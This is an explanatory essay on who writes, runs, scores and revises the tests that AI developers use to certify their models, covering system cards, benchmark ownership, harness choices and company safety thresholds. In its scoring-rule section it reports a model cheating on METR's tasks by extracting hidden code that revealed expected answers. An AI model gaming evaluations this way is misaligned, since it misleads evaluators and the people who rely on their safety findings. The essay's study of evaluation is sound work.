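# Can the builder of an AI system own the standard by which it is measured? Independence in standards, assessment and certification

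## Who does what when a system is measured and certified

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released on 22 September 2026, is typical. Part of it covers whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic grades that danger on its own scale, where CB-1 means help with making known weapons and CB-2 means help with making new ones. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its reason is that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two of its earlier models.

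Anthropic wrote the levels, designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided what followed. The company says external testing of a separate risk, that AI could speed up AI research, produced findings consistent with its own. Its summary of chemical and biological risk mentions no outside testing. The verdict may be correct, but a hospital that buys the model, or an insurer that covers the hospital, took no part in those steps and still has to decide how much to trust the verdict. Most people who deal with AI systems are in that position. Business Standard reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that AI developers still do much of their safety testing internally, although technology companies have called for independent assessment.

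### The roles and their names

Older industries divide this work among several organisations and have an agreed vocabulary for it. The standard glossary is *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, process, person, claim or other object fulfils specified requirements. The table shows who does what for an electric kettle, and who did it for Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5.

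| Role | What it involves | An electric kettle | Opus 5.5, chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Develops the product | The manufacturer | Anthropic |
| Standard-setter | Writes and changes the measurement standard: what to measure, by what procedure, with what pass mark | A committee at a standards body | Anthropic |
| Assessor | Applies the standard to the product | A testing laboratory | Anthropic |
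| Certifier | States formally, as a third party, that the product meets the criteria | A certification body, sometimes the same firm as the laboratory | None named |
| Accreditor | Confirms that the assessor or certifier is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body | None named |
| Payer | Pays for the assessment | Usually the manufacturer | Anthropic |
| Relying party | Acts on the result without having produced it | Shoppers, retailers, insurers | Customers, regulators, the public |

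ISO/IEC classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product does the work, as when a manufacturer tests its own kettles. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product does it, such as a retail chain that tests kettles before stocking them. ISO/IEC also place consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An assessment is still first-party if the manufacturer hires an outside consultant but controls the work, so an AI company's statement that outside experts helped with its testing does not establish which kind of assessment took place.

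Payment does not appear in these definitions. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a laboratory can take the manufacturer's fee and remain a third party, though money and other ties may still matter. Some AI assessors avoid the fee. Gray Swan, a start-up that ranks AI models on safety, says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But Gray Swan has also worked with a company whose models it ranks. It developed 12 safety tests jointly with the chip company Nvidia, whose open models did badly in its ranking for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting gaps in a test without doing the task).

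In ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement that a product meets the requirements is a declaration if the provider makes it and certification if a third party does. A company that announces that its own model passed has made a declaration, however thorough the testing was. Accreditation is a third party's statement about an assessor's competence, impartiality and consistency in a specific kind of work, so it covers the assessor, not the products it assesses. A certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself. The certifier can repeat its checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

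ISO and IEC call whoever develops and maintains an assessment scheme its owner. They allow the owner to be a public authority, a trade association or the assessing body itself. They also distinguish members, who help to write the rules, from participants, who only work under them. For example, a kettle manufacturer with a seat on the standards committee is a member, while a competitor that buys the published standard and follows it is a participant.

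### Measurement, requirement and decision

Suppose a laboratory boils a kettle and finds that the handle reaches 50°C. This measurement gives a quantity. The standard's requirement, a maximum of 55°C, sets how much is acceptable. Granting the certificate is a decision by the certification body, and stocking the kettle is a decision by the retailer.

People can agree on how to measure a risk and still disagree about what to require. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made this point about AI in *Role of Standards* (2024). Some standards give ways to measure a risk without naming the level at which it becomes unacceptable. Such standards stay useful over time, but governments and the public cannot infer from compliance that the risk is acceptable. In face recognition, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested the accuracy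 of privately developed systems since 2002 and published the results, including differences in accuracy by race and gender. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference is tolerable. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that a standard for auditing bias may have to set that limit.

Deciding what counts as fair or robust in an AI system involves values as well as engineering. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) contrasts AI with children's booster seats, for which engineers understand the relevant measures and tests well. The institute doubts that industry-led standards bodies have the right incentives or the legitimacy to make such decisions for AI. That doubt applies more strongly to a single company that sets the standard for its own product, though one company can move quickly, and nobody else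 may have proposed a standard yet.

ISO/IEC use "decision" narrowly, to mean the conclusion that a product has or has not been shown to meet the requirements. In AI, the people who reach that conclusion often also decide what to do about it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) describes such a case from September 2026, in which OpenAI determined that an upcoming model needed additional safety measures before launch. That finding was inconvenient for OpenAI, so first-party assessments do not always favor the product, but it is hard for a relying party to know when they have.

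### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Much of the detail in ordinary product standards is there to make measurements reliable. The US standard for child car seats is more than 18,000 words long and, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, requires laboratories to wash the test dummies' clothes at between 71°C and 82°C. Specifying more of the procedure makes two laboratories less likely to get different results from the same seat.

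AI tests are often less settled than this. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November 2026 Anthropic cautioned that results can shift with small design choices, such as the order of the answer options or whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Anthropic recommended that developers report statistical uncertainty and record their test configurations so that others can reproduce the result. It also advised checking AI graders against human experts, because many tests now use one model to mark another's answers.

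Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* explains that the idea comes from psychometrics, the study of educational and intelligence testing in people. One of Anthropic's examples shows how validity differs from reliability. Suppose a developer scores a model's safety in conversations about suicide by how often the model refuses to answer. A model that always refuses will get a perfect score every time, so the test is reliable. But the test is not a valid measure of safety, because the same model will turn away a person in crisis without offering support or directing them to human help.

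The gap widens as claims get broader. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) takes the case of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and asks what would justify the further claim that the system can reason. That depends on whether olympiad problems cover all the components of reasoning and nothing else, whether success carries over to textbook linear algebra in a different format, and whether the result agrees with other measures of reasoning. Each of these questions can have a different answer, so a test can be valid for the claim that a system solves olympiad problems but weak for the claim that it reasons well. The claim therefore needs checking along with the score. Anthropic wrote in the post that Ryan quotes, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval (evaluation) behind it."

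### Benchmarks, evaluations, harnesses and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare models. In Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, researchers who studied benchmarks advise benchmark makers to publish uncertainty estimates, analyse the failures and explain why the tasks represent the ability being measured. One academic who reviewed the study said these are, in a sense, well-known practices for any valid scientific paper.

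A capability evaluation is a wider effort to find out what a model can do, and it may use benchmarks, expert judgement or a specially built environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network as a hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was about 15 hours. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI tested versions without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, and it described the results as a minimum. Failing such a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, since it might have done better with a different set-up.

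Much of the set-up is the harness, the software around a model during a test. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and stores notes for it between steps. A model may fail to write a working program unless the harness lets it run the code and read the error messages, so the score depends on both the model and the harness.

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a company has said it will treat a model as more dangerous and add protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings on two models the company released together in November. Both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz,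 a frequent critic of the AI companies, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had met the self-improvement threshold.

These thresholds mostly describe an ability in words, whereas the kettle standard gives a temperature. To conclude that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, Anthropic had to weigh a set of results against a description of what help with novel weapons would look like. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups evaluations by the threshold they bear on, and one of its headings refers to evaluations used "to inform the assessment" of Critical cyber capabilities. Someone has to judge what the scores show about the threshold, and an outsider who has only the scores cannot repeat that judgement.

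### Why a model is harder to certify than a kettle

Kettles of one type leave the factory nearly identical and stay that way, so a laboratory can test a few and a certifier can vouch for the rest. AI models, however, change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, reports new safety results for an update to two existing models. A certificate for the earlier versions would have covered models that many users were no longer using.

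Test results can differ even within one version of a system. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers variants built on the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one test, which used requests for help in evading screening, an early variant rarely refused when the external filters (classifiers that check for biological misuse) were switched off. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. All these results are correct for GPT-6.2 Astra, but they give opposite impressions of it. A useful certificate would have to name the variant, the safeguards in place and the date.

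SecureBio's report led to a change before launch, which shows what outside testing can add. The updated configurations arrived on 6 November, and the final report was due a week later. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws on standards in banking, workplace safety, medical devices and other fields to recommend that US agencies establish processes for re-testing AI systems as they change, with the rigour of re-testing depending on the risk. Without a rule of this kind, a certifier must either start again with every update or let the certificate become out of date as the product changes.

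Outsiders can also review a builder's reasoning without testing the model itself. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research in the company's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in particular to a survey on use of the model, which provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and broad questions. This does not show that Anthropic's conclusion is false, and METR could find the weakness only because Anthropic had written its argument down. Anyone who has to rely on such a document still has to judge how much a builder's own measurement is worth and what would make it worth more.

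## What it means to own a measurement standard

One committee can own a kettle standard outright. With AI tests, one organisation may write the questions, another pay for them and a third run them, and any of the three can change the result. It helps to treat ownership as eight separate powers, much as lawyers treat ownership of land as a bundle of rights that several people can share:

1. Defining the quantity, such as the temperature of a kettle's handle.
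2. Writing the procedure, such as how much water to boil and where to put the thermometer.
3. Choosing and holding the test items. For a kettle these are the samples that go to the laboratory. For an AI model they are the questions or tasks, with their answers.
4. Setting the scoring rule, which turns what the tester observed into a result.
5. Setting the pass mark, such as 55°C.
6. Running the test.
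7. Reporting the result, including when and with what explanation.
8. Revising or retiring the standard.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes a similar audit for definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The audit asks who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies against it, which outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones argues that if a company profits from a definition it wrote, that interest counts against using the definition as a public standard, though the definition may still be a good one.

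People often speak of AI evaluations as if they were formal standards. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) warn that this lends the evaluations authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. Many of the tests that AI companies quote were not developed and approved in this way. A single organisation can write and change one without anyone else's agreement.

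### The quantity

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic took the scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

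The share of AI research that Anthropic has automated depends on which ratings count as automated. It is zero if only AL5 counts, 26% if AL4 also counts, and above 90% if AL3 counts too. Anthropic disclosed all three figures, though the headlines used 26%.

None of the three measures how much faster the work goes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* focuses on that question. Its author doubts a claimed fourfold gain in productivity and estimates, with low confidence, that AI speeds up the staff's labour by a factor of about 1.55. The author considers speed-up among the most relevant measures of how close AI research is to full automation. A company could report a high share of AI-led work even if its research moved only a little faster.

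Epoch AI wrote the scale, but Anthropic decided to apply it, selected the evidence (Slack messages and other internal records) and rated it with its own models. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the index will be too high, and outsiders cannot check without the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could in principle repeat the ratings.

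Broad claims leave the most room for choosing a convenient quantity to measure. Aguilera Briones took the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence of AI replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not settle whether any system is AGI.

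### The procedure

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another on the same set of games.

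ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the adapter, 34 points above its best score under the Standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 under the Standard harness.

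OpenAI had argued for such a change five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers noticed that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI ran the public games with its own settings, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its products, and recommended that others test with them too.

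That is a reasonable argument, and OpenAI made it publicly, with figures. The adapter score is more useful to a customer who wants to know how Astra will perform in OpenAI's products. But comparing Astra with a competitor's model requires a common procedure, which is lost if every builder supplies its own. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness for that reason, and adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It will now publish both scores with labels. The better harness can also come from someone other than the model's builder. Nvidia built one that raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

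### The test items

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded the work. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission before the o3 announcement, when it made the partnership public. It did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, when it published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and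 publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

OpenAI therefore held the items while Epoch kept the right to run the test. That gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors even if it never trained a model on the problems, because a developer can learn from a test's style and difficulty or use the problems to choose between versions of a model. According to The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training. Neither Epoch nor The Decoder described any sign that OpenAI broke the agreement, but the mathematicians who contributed problems and the readers who saw the o3 score had no way to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

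Besiroglu said in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the held-out problems enabled Epoch to verify results independently. But Epoch was still finalising the set when it published its clarification, so nobody could have used the finished set to check o3's score in December.

Epoch acknowledged that it had not communicated clearly enough, especially with the mathematicians, many of whom did not know who was paying for the work. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information when it releases a benchmark. Ownership of the 300 problems did not change, and OpenAI later commissioned harder ones.

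### The scoring rule

METR, the non-profit evaluator, summarises a model's ability in software work as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours (METR, 2026). All three came from the same test runs and differed only in how METR counted cheating.

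METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours but removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

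Counting cheating as failure and counting it as success both have some merit. A model that copies the answer has not done the task, but it might have done it honestly if the environment had blocked the shortcut, so marking it as a failure can understate its ability. The choice of rule also affects how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol came out roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If cheating counts as success, Sol appears to be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

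METR published all three figures but considered none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR owned the scoring rule throughout, but when the rule gave no clear answer, METR relied partly on the builder's own numbers.

### The pass mark

The tests above have no built-in pass mark. AI companies set the levels at which a result has consequences, in documents they write themselves. In its revised definitions, OpenAI describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards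 during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

The word "sufficiently" leaves much to OpenAI's judgement. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards but does not make the final decisions, according to The Decoder. The group is internal, so its separation from the people building the model depends on how OpenAI organises itself.

OpenAI changed its own standard for releasing models in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the revised framework, it would consider releasing one with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar model, Fortune (2025) reported. A model ruled out in March could therefore be considered for release in May because a competitor had released a similar one in between. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as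 a risk category, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and noted that the earlier version had a Critical level for a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

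Anthropic has changed its rules in a similar direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links levels of capability to the protections a model needs. Semafor reported that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Both companies can argue that holding back alone does little good if a less careful competitor goes ahead. But a relying party then has to know where competitors stand, as well as the test result, to work out what the threshold requires.

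Some revisions tighten a standard. Google DeepMind (2025) tightened the wording of its critical capability levels to identify the most serious threats, and in April 2026 it added a further set of levels to track in some areas. A standard's strictness also depends on how the builder reads its existing thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI adopted a stricter reading than it had to by treating doubt as a reason to announce a problem.

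Outsiders can apply a builder's thresholds but cannot change them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR separately used OpenAI's definitions to judge that Sol had not reached the Critical threshold. Company thresholds are also becoming part of legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

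### Running the test and reporting the result

Even when a test's tasks are fixed, whoever runs it decides which ones to count. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each of which asks a model to fix a real fault in open-source software. Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as needing internet access that the tester's computers do not allow. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch itself uses 484. Dropping 23 tasks, as OpenAI did, can move a score by up to 4.6 percentage points. By comparison, the best published score rose by only 6 points in the six months before February 2026.

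An outside tester also needs access to the model. For METR's work on Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse or limit such access. It loses that control if anyone can download the model, and METR lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement.

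Control over reporting can matter even after an independent tester has finished. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR advised readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. The published report kept its unflattering account of cheating, which suggests OpenAI did not use this right. Readers would have less reason for confidence if METR had not disclosed the arrangement.

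Builders also publish results in launch posts, which reach many more people than a tester's report. After Astra's launch, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous improvement over Sol. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made the same mistake, although ARC Prize had published both Astra scores on launch day.

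OpenAI then changed some of the published numbers. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found changes to five metrics. Astra's rate of hallucination (stating false things as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which OpenAI was reporting for comparison, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. This would take little effort, and without it readers cannot tell whether a figure was corrected or replaced with a more convenient one. The same problem arises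 when companies choose which scores to submit to a leaderboard.

### Revising and retiring the standard

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by revising SWE-bench, a test developed by others. The original marked some correct answers as wrong and described some tasks too vaguely to solve. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted the test partly for its own safety framework. At the time, the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the framework's Medium level for autonomy. Other companies adopted the test, and it became a standard feature of model launches.

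*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) audits 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a model could write working code and still fail. By this count, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

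The audit also found that some of the answers were in models' training data, because the tasks come from public software projects that companies train on. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI had first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other companies to use a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

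In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that advice. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the test and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions, as before, and others checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.

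These audits count in OpenAI's favour. It found fault with a benchmark it had made and promoted, reported contamination in its own model and publicly reversed a recommendation within five months. It also had the staff and computing power to do work that few outsiders could, and the tasks were public, so others could check its examples. But in the first audit, OpenAI examined only problems that its own model often failed, a good way to find tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient. And no outside body decided when to audit the benchmark or what share of faulty problems should end its use.

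OpenAI could retire the test only for its own use. Other companies could still report scores, and SWE-bench's original developers continued to maintain their own leaderboard and fix faulty tasks. OpenAI could only advise people to use SWE-bench Pro and, later, to be careful with it.

The table shows who held each power in the main cases. The last column refers to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra's cyber capabilities.

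| Power | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI-3, Astra | Time horizon, Sol | SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic's research index | OpenAI's cyber threshold, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Epoch AI | ARC Prize | METR | SWE-bench's developers | Anthropic, on Epoch AI's scale | OpenAI |
| Procedure | Epoch AI | ARC Prize; one harness uses OpenAI's features | METR | SWE-bench's developers; testers add a harness | Anthropic | OpenAI |
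| Items | OpenAI owns them; Epoch AI withholds 50 solutions | ARC Prize | METR | OpenAI chose 500 from a public set | Anthropic's internal records | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Scoring rule | Epoch AI | ARC Prize | METR | SWE-bench's developers | Anthropic, using its own models | OpenAI |
| Pass mark | None | None | None in the test; OpenAI sets its own thresholds | None in the test; OpenAI linked it to a risk level | None | OpenAI |
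| Running | Epoch AI and OpenAI | ARC Prize | METR, with access from OpenAI | Each builder; Epoch AI | Anthropic | OpenAI, with expert assessments |
| Reporting | Epoch AI and OpenAI; naming the funder needed OpenAI's permission | ARC Prize and OpenAI | METR, with OpenAI's approval | Each builder; Epoch AI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Revision | Epoch AI; OpenAI commissions additions | ARC Prize | METR | OpenAI and SWE-bench's developers | Anthropic | OpenAI |

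## The argument against standards owned by the builder

An AI company designs a safety test, runs it on its own model and announces that the model passed. Someone can doubt the announcement without suspecting the company of lying. The argument for doubting it has four premises:

1. A measurement standard contains choices that move the result.
2. The builder gains from a favourable result.
3. Relying parties cannot see the choices.
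4. A result that would probably have been favourable either way carries little information.

If all four premises are true, relying parties should discount a favourable result from a standard that the builder owns, giving it less weight than the same result from someone with nothing to gain. The builder may still be right that the model is safe. Each premise is a matter of degree, so the discount can be large for one claim and negligible for another.

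### Choices, gains and what outsiders can see

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores and Sol's three time horizons show how far the harness and the scoring rule can move a result. A seemingly minor choice, such as whether to count unreadable answers, can matter even more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, gives an extreme case. On one test of 1,000 questions, Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the scoring software could read, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule divides correct answers by readable answers, so Gemma-4 scores 100%. Dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the 100% will badly misjudge the model.

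The wording of an instruction can also change a model's ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) reports this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text, and a widely used leaderboard lets developers supply their own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried about 40 sensible instructions on each of 11 tasks with six small models. When they gave one model its best instructions and left the others on their defaults, that model rose from fifth place to third. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for the instructions tried, though some were far below it.

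Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this can happen without any intention to game the test, if a developer reports the instruction that worked best during development. Ordinary debugging can have the same effect. An engineer who gets a disappointing score looks for a fault in the set-up and fixes it, but has less reason to look after a good score. Every fix may be justified, but together they remove only the faults that lowered the score.

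High scores help a builder attract customers, staff and investors, and a finding that its model falls below a safety threshold lets it release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Builders also need accurate results to find and fix faults, but this does little to protect people outside the company, because a builder can keep its most informative figures for its engineers and publish others.

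Those readers often get few details. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only four reported more than one training run, and only eight reran the competing models under a common set-up. One disclosed all three of its training data mixture, amount of data and computing power. Individual counts may be slightly off because language models coded the reports, though a script checked their quotations. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) looked at papers that use one language model to grade another's answers and found that 19.8% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation.

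Builders sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that AI developers vary considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological risk, and suggested that some may leave out example questions for fear of revealing dangerous information. But whatever the reason, a relying party who cannot see the questions cannot judge how hard they were.

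### How much a pass should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, quantifies the fourth premise. Suppose that half of all systems are safe, and that a strict test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Among 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, 90 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones will pass. Since 90 of the 100 systems that pass are safe, a system that passes has a 90% chance of being safe.

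Now suppose the builder's choices have shaped the test so that 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones pass. This time 155 systems pass, 95 of them safe, so a pass raises belief in safety from 50% to only about 61%. In general:

P(safe | pass) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × u)

Here p is the belief in safety before the test, s is the share of safe systems that pass and u is the share of unsafe systems that pass. How much a pass should raise the belief in safety depends mainly on the ratio of s to u, which is 9 for the strict test and about 1.6 for the lenient one. The lenient test does not look like a sham, because it fails 40% of unsafe systems and its builder can truthfully point to systems that failed it.

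Anyone who mistakes the lenient test for the strict one will be 90% confident when they should be 61% confident. Someone who knows that both kinds exist, and thinks them equally likely, should be about 73% confident. That is too low for a builder who used the strict test, whose result warrants 90%. Careful builders are therefore trusted less than they should be when outsiders cannot tell their tests from lenient ones, which gives them a reason of their own to let others check.

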